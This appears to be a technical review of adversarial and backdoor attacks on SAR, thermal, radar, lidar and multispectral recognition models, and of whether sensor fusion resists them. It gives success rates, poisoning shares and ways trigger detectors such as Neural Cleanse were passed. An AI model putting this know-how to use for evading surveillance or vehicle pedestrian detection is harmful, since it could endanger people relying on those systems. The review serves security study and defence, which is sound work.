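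The simplest way to attack a model that recognises objects in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images is to alter the pixels of the stored image. Many studies have done this successfully, but the altered image may not correspond to anything that could exist on the ground. An attacker can't set the pixels directly by changing the scene, because a computer constructs them from radar echoes.

To change the image, the attacker has to add something that changes the echoes. The brightness of each pixel then depends on how the echoes combine:

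brightness = | echo from the original scene + echo from the added object |

Each echo has a strength and a phase, and the vertical bars mean that the image keeps only the strength of the sum. Two equal echoes add up to one twice as strong if they are in phase and cancel if they are in opposite phase. At 9.6 gigahertz, the frequency of the most widely used test images, the wavelength is about 3.1 centimetres. Moving the added object 0.8 centimetres further from the radar lengthens the round trip by half a wavelength, which can make echoes that reinforced each other cancel instead.

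Making chosen pixels brighter is much easier than making them darker, which requires absorbing the echo or cancelling it precisely. A single reflector also affects a small group of pixels, so the attacker can't set each one separately. The reflector's brightness changes with the direction of the radar, so a pattern that works from the north may disappear from the east.

Some computed patterns would violate the geometry of the scene. Tall objects cast radar shadows, areas that the signal doesn't reach, so a real reflector there would return nothing. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, point out that an earlier method could place bright reflections inside these shadows. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, found more generally that methods that accounted for how objects scatter radar still applied this to finished images and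 left out the process that creates those images. They call such attacks "pseudo-physical".

### Reflectors seen from unknown directions

Lemeire and colleagues tried to close part of this gap by simulating the whole process, from the reflection of each pulse to the finished image. Their paper, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, describes an attack that uses corner reflectors on and around a vehicle to make a recognition model mistake it for another type. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction, but Lemeire and colleagues searched for a single arrangement of reflectors that would work from any direction.

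They added the simulated reflections to images from MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of vehicle and other targets. The model under attack classified 99.6% of unaltered test images correctly. With the reflections added, it misclassified 69.1% of the images it had got right. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and the radar's specifications but not of the viewing angles.

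Randomly placed reflectors covering the same range of directions fooled the model only 7.4% of the time. Within the simulation, this is strong evidence that the effect depended on the reflectors' arrangement and not just on the added bright spots. Doubling the number of reflectors raised the success rate to 82.2%, but made the vehicle more conspicuous and took more work to prepare.

When the attacker knew the exact viewing angles, the success rate reached 99.2%, but this test used the same images the software had designed the attack for. When the estimated angles could be off by up to 45 degrees, a single reflector succeeded 47.3% of the time. High success rates from studies with known angles are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work if an aircraft approached from an unexpected direction.

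Knowing the target model had a less consistent effect. Arrangements designed for the main model fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, a higher rate than in the white-box test. Arrangements designed for other models were generally less effective when transferred, and MobileNetV2 was the most resistant target throughout. An attacker with the wrong substitute model could succeed much less often than the main reported rate.

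Results in the field would probably differ, for several reasons. The simulation ignores signals that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, as well as cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. The MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to choose how bright the reflectors would appear. The researchers also assume exact placement, and the reflectors would need to be realigned if the vehicle moved relative to them.

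All the MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles, and the researchers used some for training and others for testing. The model's 99.6% accuracy may therefore partly reflect scene features learned in training. A model trained on the same vehicle types in many places could respond differently to the reflectors.

Lemeire and colleagues still state in their October 2026 revision that nobody has published a validated end-to-end flight test of this kind of attack. No such test appears to have been published since then, as of early December 2026. Armed forces may have tested such attacks in secret, but the public evidence for attacks on SAR recognition comes from simulations and altered images.

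Corner reflectors show up in SAR images, and operators regularly use them to calibrate their radars. No test has yet shown whether a real arrangement of reflectors would produce the predicted pattern accurately enough to fool a recognition model in images taken from a moving aircraft or satellite.

### Adversarial patterns as jamming

An attacker can also produce an adversarial pattern with a jammer, which gives more control over the signal than a reflector does. In *An Active Jammer-based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined a simulated jamming signal with the target's echoes before forming the image. In tests on MSTAR, the attack fooled models 90.88% of the time on average, and at most 75.57% of the time when transferred to models it was not designed for.

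Zhou and colleagues looked for the weakest interference that would still cause a mistake, rather than overwhelming the echo with noise. This could let a smaller jammer protect a target or make the jamming harder to notice. However, the attack depends on the recognition model as well as the radar. A human analyst might also still recognise the vehicle, whereas enough noise would hide it from both the analyst and the model. The tests used existing images, so they don't show whether a real jammer could reproduce the signal accurately during a flight.

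*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) also describes its pattern as a form of jamming, but tests it only by subtracting brightness from ships in 100 stored images. The detector's mAP fell from 97.9% (96.7% in the paper's text) to 37.2%, and the share of ships it missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%. A real jammer can only add a signal, so it would have to cancel part of each ship's echo by matching its phase, which the study doesn't demonstrate.

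The comparison with other methods also favoured the new pattern, because Zhang, Qin and Wang positioned it using the correct labels for the ships but placed the competing patterns at random. They report no test in which they only dimmed the ships by the same amount. That test would serve the same purpose as the random-placement control, since a faint ship is harder to detect whatever pattern the dimming has.

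Adversarial jamming can also target a radar's defences. Some newer radars use a neural network to identify the type of jamming they face so they can choose a response. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) considers small changes to a jamming signal that would make this network misidentify it. Before the signal reaches the network, the radar compares it with the transmitted pulse and suppresses whatever doesn't match. This processing may remove a change that fools the network on a stored recording, so the attacker has to design changes that survive it.

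## Backdoor triggers in infrared, radar and lidar models

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker creates in a model during training, unlike an adversarial pattern, which exploits an existing one. Researchers have planted backdoors in thermal, radar and lidar models, using triggers that worked on real sensors.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

The usual way in is data poisoning. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training examples and changes their labels. To make a detector ignore cars, for example, the attacker adds a certain object to pictures of cars and deletes the boxes around those cars. Training then reduces the sum of two errors:

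total loss = loss on honest examples + loss on poisoned examples

The network can learn to find cars but ignore them when the trigger is present. The attacker doesn't need access to the training code, and often doesn't need to know which network the developer will use.

A test on clean data measures only the first of these errors, which is why a backdoored model can pass it.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to insert a backdoor: changing the weights of a finished model and altering the network's design. It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. A developer who starts from a downloaded model is exposed to all three methods.

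Developers could avoid much of the risk by recording and labelling all their own data, but this is expensive for infrared and radar. Bi, Singha and colleagues, in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (2025), point out that a radar system for recognising activities needs samples from many environments. An operator would struggle to collect these alone and may turn to public datasets or individual contributors. Xu, Bai and colleagues, in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), note that satellite images take so long to label that researchers often use other people's datasets or trained models.

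Outside data is also harder to check in these fields. Few people could tell from a radar recording of a hand gesture whether its label is right, whereas anyone can see when a car in a photograph has no bounding box.

### A thermal trigger switched by temperature

*Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor attack on thermal detectors. The trigger was a cheap sign that an attacker can heat by remote control. The sign's temperature determines whether the backdoor is active, so the attacker can switch the effect on and off without any visible change.

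The attack has two versions. In one, the trigger affects the car next to it. In the other, it affects every car within a certain distance of it in the image, and the temperature sets that distance. Either version can make the detector miss cars or label them as people.

The highest success rate in physical tests was 98.38%, for making the model miss cars when the sign was cool. When the sign was warm, the model missed only 8.69% of the cars. The sign was the same in both cases, so it did not cause the misses simply by blocking the camera's view.

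In digital tests, a model trained on triggers in only one temperature range still responded more than half the time to triggers outside that range. Yin and colleagues had to alter additional training images to make the model's response depend on the trigger's temperature.

They also tested how much of the data an attacker has to poison. In these digital tests, software added uniform blocks to FLIR's public thermal images to try to make YOLOv5 label cars as people.

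| Share of data poisoned | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 52.83% | 85.33% | 92.50% | 97.30% | 97.87% |

One contributor could plausibly supply 5% of a 10,000-image training set, or 500 images. But the physical tests used a total share of 20%, including the images that taught the model to ignore the wrong temperature, so the 98.38% figure doesn't show that a few poisoned images are enough to make a physical trigger work.

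### How far the thermal result generalises

Yin and colleagues trained the models for their physical tests on small sets of footage recorded in the same few places where they tested them. For the version of the attack that affects single cars, they drove a camera along one route through a car park, with and without triggers, and collected 788 clean frames and 472 with triggers. For the other version, they fixed the camera beside the road, kept the trigger in one position, and collected 800 clean frames and 488 with the trigger.

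With so many near-duplicate frames, a model can do well on such a test by memorizing the scene. The set-up also gives the attacker an unusual advantage, because the training data include the real trigger at the site of the attack. Someone who poisons a public dataset would seldom know where a customer will install the camera.

In research on ordinary cameras, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that backdoors work far less well when the trigger's position or appearance differs from that in the training images. *BadDet+* (2026) cites a similar finding, that object detectors trained with synthetic triggers often fail to respond to physical ones. The thermal study shows that a backdoor can respond to a real heated object, but provides little evidence of how often it would do so in a new place.

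The effect on clean accuracy also varied. In the digital tests, poisoning usually lowered the detector's mAP on clean images by a few points or less. When the attacker tried to affect a very large area around the trigger, mAP for people fell by 31.8 points on clean images, which any acceptance test should catch. In the car park, a buyer who compared the models on clean images alone would have chosen the backdoored one, because its mAP for people was 9.2 points higher than the unpoisoned model's 88.3%. The backdoored model probably did better because its training set contained more footage.

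### Defences against the thermal backdoor

Yin and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection method. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign other objects to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the method flags it as suspicious. The anomaly scores were 1.22 for the single-car attack and 1.77 for the area attack, both below the detection threshold of 2.

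The Neural Cleanse scores are weaker evidence of stealth than they seem. Neural Cleanse was designed for models that classify whole images, so the researchers adapted it by cutting individual objects out of the FLIR images, which may remove a trigger beside the car. The reported scores are also for the class "car", but in most of the digital tests the trigger made the model label cars as people, so Neural Cleanse should flag "person" instead.

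They also tried pruning, which removes neurons to try to remove the backdoor. In their example, the attack's success rate fell only to 63.33%, while recognition of people fell from 78.3% to 26.2% and recognition of cars from 81.7% to 42.7%, which would make the detector useless for driving.

### Radar that recognises gestures

Bi and colleagues attacked a millimetre-wave radar system that recognises six hand gestures. The trigger was a small metal reflector worn on the body, which made the system mistake one gesture for another. The clean dataset contained 8,640 recordings of three people in a hallway, and a model without the backdoor classified 99.42% of test recordings correctly.

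The researchers carried out the attack in a classroom to show that it works outside the room where the operator collected its data. It succeeded 84% of the time, and 82% with the reflector hidden under clothing. When they didn't carefully choose where to wear the reflector and which parts of each recording to poison, the success rate fell to 48%. It was easier to make the model misclassify a gesture as its mirror image, such as a push as a pull, than as an unrelated gesture.

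The injection rate was 0.4, which is high, but Bi and colleagues don't say what this is a share of. If it means 40% of the recordings of one gesture, that is about 7% of a dataset with six equally common gestures. If it means 40% of all recordings, the attacker would practically be the main supplier of the data. Accuracy on clean data also dropped to between about 90% and 95%, which an operator could notice by comparison with a model without the backdoor.

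The change of room provides limited evidence because the poisoned recordings seem to come from the same classroom sessions as the test recordings, so the model may have learned to associate the classroom itself with the wrong answer. Testing the same gestures there without a reflector would show whether it had, but the study reports no such test. It proposes two defences but tests neither: a separate model that detects reflectors, and extra training data in which recordings with triggers have correct labels.

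Recognising gestures is also a much simpler task than monitoring a site. The study shows that a radar model can learn a physical trigger, but not that an intruder could use one to get past a commercial alarm.

### Lidar triggers and the material they are made of

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, AAAI 2026) addresses the gap between digital and physical triggers more directly. Lidar records where each surface is and how strongly it reflects the laser, so a physical trigger may produce different data from a simulation that ignored its material. The researchers chose a highly reflective coating and simulated how a lidar would record it.

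They poisoned KITTI, a widely used public driving dataset, with these simulated triggers. Then they tested the models on about 500 new recordings of a real trigger, a small coated plate disguised as a car sticker. This design is more realistic than the thermal study's because neither the test site nor the physical trigger appeared in the training data.

Chaturvedi and colleagues report a headline success rate of 93.50%. In most of their tests, the attack was meant to make the detector draw too small a box around the car, and they define success as the proportion by which the box shrinks, not the proportion of attacks that worked. In a separate test on one detector, the attack was meant to make the car disappear, and 95.33% of the boxes vanished.

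The attack also had a 95.91% success rate on a model that combines lidar with a camera, even though the researchers poisoned only the lidar data used in training. The model had apparently learned to rely on the lidar data when the trigger was present, although the camera images still showed a car of normal size.

Plain paper versions of the trigger are the most informative control. They look much like the coated plate to a person but reflect the laser differently, and they still reached 46% to 51% on the combined model, so about half of the measured effect didn't depend on the special coating. One metal version did worse than paper, at 37%. The paper signs may have worked because the model had learned to respond to any flat object in that position. Part of the shrinkage may also be unrelated to the backdoor, which could be checked by testing the same signs on a model without the backdoor.

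### Satellite images

The satellite cases that Xu and colleagues describe are digital. In the first, Brewer and colleagues added a white square to stored images and gave them false labels, so that the model misclassified any image containing the square. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) made the trigger harder to see by blending a second picture into the whole image. The model produced false maps of the ground when given an image altered this way.

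An attacker on the ground couldn't activate either trigger, because both require changing the stored satellite image. Someone with that access could often erase the object they want to hide. A backdoor could still be useful, for instance if analysts check the images by eye and a visible alteration would reveal the attack. Xu and colleagues treated physical triggers for satellite images as an open question, and suggested that the many bands of hyperspectral data might make triggers harder to notice.

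### What TrojAI found about detection

TrojAI tested whether a buyer can find a backdoor by examining a finished model. The programme began in 2019 with image classifiers and later added object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and cybersecurity models. Its test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran competitors' detection software on models the competitors had never seen. No round was devoted to thermal, radar or lidar data.

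The two most successful methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, which is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does, and is slower but was arguably more successful.

The two rounds on object detectors are the most relevant here because their triggers could delete, add, move or relabel boxes. The programme scored entries by AUC, the probability that an entry rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A team from Purdue University scored 0.96 in the first round and 0.93 in the second, which used more varied data and network designs. Its method took a few minutes per model, while earlier ones took about 50 hours.

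These scores are impressive, but a buyer could trust a scanner's alarms much less if backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test where half the models have backdoors, nine alarms in ten are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the scanner will flag about 100 clean models for each backdoored one it finds.

False alarms were a persistent problem even in TrojAI. Clean models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that can behave like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. An attacker could exploit one without poisoning anything, so a clean model that gets flagged may still have a real weakness.

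The detection programs also tended to be specific to the round they were built for, and adapting them to a new kind of data took a lot of work. One that performs well on photographs shouldn't be assumed to work on radar until it has been tested there.

Weak backdoors may also be harder to find. Four teams scored a perfect 1.0 in a round on language models, but when testers ran their programs on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. In another language-model round, the typical loss was small. Weak backdoors still matter for vehicles and cameras because a trigger that works half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The thermal model with 1% poisoned data was in this range.

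### Removing a backdoor

Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

A perfect repair has a fidelity of 1. If the thermal backdoor started at about 97% success, the pruning example removed about 35% of it and kept 52% of the accuracy on cars, which gives a fidelity of 0.18. The best result Reese and colleagues report for image classifiers was at least 0.94, from a program that corrects the model's internal signals while the model runs. But its developers trained it on a collection of models with known backdoors, and nobody has published a comparable collection for thermal or radar detectors.

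When the developer has the training data, checking it before training may be more practical. TrojAI concentrated on finished models and did only a little work on checking data. If 5% of the images have false labels, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If 1% have false labels, the chance falls to 63%, and reaching 95% takes a sample of about 300.

One false label is weak evidence of tampering, since ordinary datasets contain mistakes. Several unlabeled cars beside the same kind of sign would be much stronger evidence. Reviewing labels fails if reviewers can't interpret the recordings, as with much radar data, or if the attack leaves every label correct. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on photographs.

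Software can help find poisoned training examples by grouping the examples according to how the network responds to them internally. Brewer and colleagues tried this on satellite images, where poisoned examples can form a separate cluster within their class. Xu and colleagues note that the method is slow on large datasets.

### Who could do this, and whether anyone has

People who contribute recordings, label them, host datasets, supply pre-trained models or work for the developer could plant a backdoor. Outside contributors are in the weakest position because they can't control what share of the final dataset they supply, and the developer may relabel their recordings. They have a better chance with a small specialised dataset, where one source can easily provide a tenth of the data.

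Dataset hosts and model suppliers can spread a backdoor to many developers at once. Six of the thermal studies described earlier used the same public images, so one altered copy could have affected all of them. Reese and colleagues also describe how an attacker can buy expired web addresses that a large dataset still points to and replace the files there. Later training on clean data doesn't always remove a backdoor. Early work on image classifiers showed that one can survive when a developer adapts the model to a new task.

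An insider at a supplier could poison a fifth of the training data, the share poisoned in the thermal experiments, far more easily than an outsider could. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of AI models, although those reports don't describe a hidden trigger.

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They had run TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They did find reports of related crimes, including models that ran malicious code on the user's computer and attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter by feeding it false examples. The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but an untriggered backdoor causes no incident to report, and the scanners are not good enough to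 rule one out.

A backdoor probably isn't worth the effort for most intruders. They would have to poison the right dataset months ahead and hope that the site they want to enter buys the resulting model, whereas clothing that misleads the model requires no access to the training data. A backdoor makes more sense for a government or a dishonest supplier that expects to meet the same model many times and can wait.

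## Whether more bands and more sensors make perception harder to fool

Most of the attacks described so far target one sensor, and the usual defense is to add another. Clothing that hides someone from a thermal detector may leave them visible to an ordinary camera, and a false radar echo doesn't show up in a photograph. This redundancy argument relies on four assumptions: an attacker has to deceive every sensor, the sensors fail independently, the model uses all of them, and the system notices when they disagree and responds safely.

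### Early, middle and late fusion

A system can combine data from its sensors at three points. In early fusion, one network processes the combined raw data, for example a colour photograph with a thermal image added as a fourth channel. In middle fusion, a separate network extracts features from each sensor's data, and a later stage merges the features. In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the system combines the detectors' bounding boxes and confidence scores.

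Early fusion can pick up faint evidence spread across several sensors, but it needs closely aligned data. Late fusion may lose that evidence because each detector alone may find too little to report, but it lets engineers test or replace each detector separately. Zhou, Wu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) that most recent models that combine a camera with radar use middle fusion.

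With late fusion, whether an attacker has to deceive every sensor depends on the rule for combining detections and on what the attacker wants.

| Rule | To hide a real person | To create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Report anything that either sensor detects | Fool both sensors | Fool one sensor |
| Report only what both sensors detect | Fool one sensor | Fool both sensors |

Two sensors therefore can't make both attacks harder at once. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker has to fool two of them for either attack. Averaging the scores can fail when only one sensor is fooled. If a visible-light detector with a clear view gives a pedestrian 0.8 and an attack has pushed the thermal score down to 0.05, the average is 0.425, and a threshold of 0.5 discards the pedestrian.

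### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose a system reports anything that either of its two sensors detects, and each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians. The share that the system misses is

missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two sensors each miss 10% of people and their failures are independent, a system that needs only one detection misses 1%, or 10 people in 1,000 encounters. If objects that defeat the first sensor also defeat the second in 70% of cases, the system misses 7%, or 70 people.

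Each sensor has the same 10% miss rate in both cases, so testing the sensors separately can't distinguish the two cases. A tester has to count how often both sensors miss the same person. Some causes of misses affect several sensors even without an attacker. A parked van can hide a child from both a camera and a lidar, and two detectors trained on the same kinds of scene may both do badly in an unfamiliar one. An attacker can add another shared cause, so a low joint miss rate in ordinary driving is weak evidence about the rate under attack.

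### One object that fools two cameras

In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed a single patch to fool a visible-light detector and a thermal detector at the same time. They varied the patch's outline because an outline can appear in both kinds of image.

In digital tests, the patch made both detectors miss the person in 73.33% of images when both were YOLOv3 and 69.17% when both were Faster R-CNN. The target model had recognised the person with high confidence in all 120 test images, so hard images alone do not explain the misses. Circles, squares and other simple shapes of the same size in the same places succeeded only 5.23% of the time on average, which is good evidence that the designed outline mattered.

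With a real patch, the success rate was 73.5% when the person faced the cameras from 4 metres away. It fell to 46.5% at an angle of 30 degrees and to 57% outdoors. These figures are rough, because each comes from about 200 frames of a 20-second recording.

Wei and colleagues attacked two separate detectors. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* extended the test to detectors that fuse visible and thermal images. Five volunteers wore the clothing indoors and outdoors, and the researchers recorded 5,220 pairs of images from all sides at 2 to 15 metres. The table gives the share of people that each detector missed.

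| Detector | Ordinary clothing | Random pattern | Designed clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Separate, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Separate, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so nearly all of the increase came from the design. None of the three kinds of fusion prevented the attack. The fused detectors missed more people than the separate ones, but they are older models and also did worse with ordinary clothing, so this isn't evidence that fusion made them weaker.

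The results give the separate detectors' individual miss rates, 61.2% and 64.4%, but not how often both missed the same person, which is the important figure. Both must have failed in at least 26% of the images and could have failed in as many as 61%, with 39% expected if the failures were independent. Even 26% is much higher than ordinary clothing could have produced, since the visible detector missed only 9.4% of people in ordinary clothing.

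### Sensors that the model barely uses

A second sensor offers little protection if the model has learned to rely on the first. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five models that combine a camera and radar. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate the distance to everything in the picture. The researchers took recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and used software to add eight disturbances to the camera images (seven kinds of blur and a lens distortion) and three to the radar data (wrong distances, false points and missing points).

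The camera disturbances reduced detection accuracy far more. The table shows the drop in each detection model's mean average precision, relative to its score on unaltered data.

| Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: strongest vertical motion blur | 25% | 25% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 4% | 8% |
| Radar: false points added, equal to 50% of the real ones | 2% | 7% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 3% | 3% |

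The camera figures may understate the harm, because Zhou and colleagues altered images from only the front camera, one of six on the cars that recorded nuScenes. Under most of the strong disturbances, RADIANT's score levelled off at about 0.27 and CRN's at about 0.35, even as the blur increased further. If the scoring covered all six cameras, the models may have missed nearly everything in front of the car while still detecting objects elsewhere.

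The distance models showed the same imbalance. The strongest vertical blur multiplied their average error by roughly two to five, while radar distances that were wrong by 200% raised it by 13% to 21%. Zhou and colleagues stress that even the mildest vertical blur raised the error by 251%, but that figure is for the worst-affected model. The other two models' errors rose by about 100% and by less than 50%.

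These results are better explained by how little the models use radar than by radar being the more secure sensor. Zhou and colleagues point out that detection models commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. Radar used this way can correct the distance to a pedestrian the camera has detected. The filtering also protects the model from false radar points, but it prevents radar from revealing a pedestrian that the camera missed.

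The researchers disturbed only one sensor at a time and did not tune any disturbance to the models, so the tests resemble sensor faults more than adversarial examples. An adaptive attacker might do more damage through the radar. The disturbances also have no common scale, so a heavy blur can't be directly compared with the loss of 70% of radar points. The researchers included no early-fusion models because they found none with public code.

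A model can also rely too heavily on the less familiar sensor, as the backdoored lidar-camera model described earlier did with its lidar.

### Which bands a satellite model relies on

Multispectral images allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train the same network on different bands and compare the results. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, did this at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. They measured how much a model relies on a band by swapping that band between images at random and leaving the others alone:

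reliance = (normal accuracy − accuracy after swapping) ÷ normal accuracy

If accuracy falls from 92% to 46% when the near-infrared band is taken from a different image, the model's reliance on that band is 0.5. If accuracy doesn't change, the reliance is zero and the band contributes nothing to the model's accuracy.

The first task was to identify types of aircraft in about 14,700 satellite images. Models given visible light, near infrared or both were all between 91.8% and 92.5% accurate. Although the two fused designs were about equally accurate, early fusion relied more on visible light and late fusion more on near infrared. Godfrey and colleagues suggest this is because visible light supplies three of the four channels in early fusion but only half of the features in late fusion.

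The second task was to label every pixel of a satellite image as ground, foliage, building, water or road. Both designs relied more on visible light, late fusion more so, and the simple explanation therefore doesn't apply here. Disturbing only the visible bands did almost as much damage as disturbing all four. A model that used near infrared alone was about as accurate on clean images as the fused models, so the undisturbed band still contained most of the necessary information, but the fused models didn't make use of it. Godfrey and colleagues trained only one model of each design for this task, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

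A companion study, *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023), added simulated snow and haze to the same kind of image. It made both effects weaker in the near infrared, because fresh snow reflects less near-infrared light than visible light, and haze also blocks less of it. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. The snow and haze scores are averages over five severity levels.

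| | Visible only | Near infrared only | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Snow | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Haze | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Both fused models did better than the visible-only one, which is good evidence that adding a band helps a model cope with bad weather. But in haze both did worse than near infrared alone, and in snow late fusion did too. A model that used whichever band was more reliable would have matched the better of its two inputs.

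### Extra bands against deliberate attacks

The extra band gave no such benefit against a backdoor. Bishoff and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, mostly to make models label foliage as buildings when a small black shape was present. Three versions of the attack succeeded 89% to 94% of the time, whichever bands or type of fusion the model used. The triggers were edited into stored images, so the test doesn't show whether a real object would work as a trigger.

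Bishoff and colleagues conclude that the additional band improves accuracy and reduces robustness, but the evidence for the loss of robustness is weak. Attacks succeeded against the fused models at most about one percentage point more often than against the visible-only model. In one version of the attack, late fusion tied for the lowest success rate. The safer conclusion is that the extra band made no difference to robustness.

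Hyperspectral sensors record many more bands, which may give an attacker more to falsify, but models that use their images can still be fooled. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, tested six models on four sets of images by making small adversarial changes to the stored data. On images of Pavia in Italy, one model's accuracy fell from 95.72% to 13.52%. Another's fell only from 99.08% to 78.65% with the same bands, so the model's design mattered a great deal. Adversarial training helped every model on every set of images, but it raised the weakest result on Pavia only to 23.38%.

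Adding more bands gives little protection for two reasons. Neighbouring narrow bands record nearly the same thing, so a hundred of them provide far fewer than a hundred independent measurements. Each band also gives the attacker another number to change, and many tiny changes can add up, as they do in ordinary images.

Keeping the model secret may not help much either. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used one hyperspectral model to design image changes that also misled other models on three public image datasets.

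All these hyperspectral attacks changed the stored data, which gives the attacker more freedom than a real surface would. Someone who paints a roof can't set each band separately, because every paint has its own spectrum. A hyperspectral sensor might therefore be much harder to fool from the ground than these figures suggest, but none of these tests measured that.

### When the sensors disagree

If an ordinary camera shows a person where a thermal camera shows nothing warm, the person may be wearing insulating clothing, or may be a picture on the side of a bus. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor to trust. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about cameras and radar. They suggest comparing each sensor's output with a prediction based on the previous few moments, but they haven't tested the idea.

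Even a system that detects a disagreement between sensors needs a safe way to respond. A surveillance system can alert a guard to check. There are fewer safe options for a car on a motorway, because ignoring the warning may kill a pedestrian and braking hard may cause a rear-end collision. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could cause the disagreement deliberately.

Many systems may never detect a conflict between sensors. In a common form of late fusion, which Khan and colleagues describe for cameras and lidar, the software treats two boxes as the same object if they overlap enough. Two boxes of equal size, offset sideways by half their width, share one third of the area they cover together. If the software requires one half, it treats them as two unconfirmed objects instead of one confirmed object. It may then report both or discard both, depending on how its designers chose to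 handle unmatched boxes.

In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) exploited this kind of mismatch in detectors that fuse visible and infrared images. They added a camouflaged patch to each object and moved the object slightly in the infrared image only, so the two images gave conflicting positions. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported nothing at either position. Against COMO, a detector built to cope with small misalignments, the attack succeeded 57% to 66% of the time on four sets of images. In one of those sets, adding the shift to the patch raised the success rate from 44% to 60%.

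Software made these changes by cutting the object out of the infrared image, filling the hole and pasting the object back nearby. Zhu and colleagues say the shift represents what happens when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times. But their software chose each shift to suit the attack, and they don't show how anyone could produce such a shift in a real scene. They also don't report results for the shift without the patch, which would show whether ordinary timing errors are enough to make an object disappear.

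Researchers often recommend sensor fusion without testing it. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies, 16 of which proposed defences based on several sensors. They say the studies often gave no evidence that the recommended fusion would stop the attack in question, especially if an attacker coordinated the deception across sensors.

### What a second sensor costs the attacker

Even if most of these results hold, a second sensor can still make attacks harder. Suppose a system reports anything that either of its two sensors detects, and each sensor independently misses 10% of people. If an attack raises one sensor's miss rate to 80% but doesn't affect the other, the system misses only 8%. To push that figure above 10%, the attacker would have to degrade both sensors.

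Researchers who attack two bands at once agree that attacking one band is not enough to fool a detector that uses both. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) describes physical attacks on a single band as ineffective against such detectors. In a journal version of their study, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues write that combining the two sensors has proven effective against existing single-band attacks. Both groups had a reason to present older attacks as inadequate, but physics supports their claim, since a printed pattern nearly vanishes in a thermal image.

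Attacks designed for both bands have also proved less reliable than their first results suggested. The 2026 clothing study retested the patch by Wei and colleagues on newer detectors, from all sides and at longer distances. The separate visible and thermal detectors missed 21% and 22% of the people holding it, compared with 9% and 12% of people in ordinary clothing. The fused detectors missed 28% to 33%. A rival group ran the test under harder conditions than the original ones, but real intruders would face hard conditions too.

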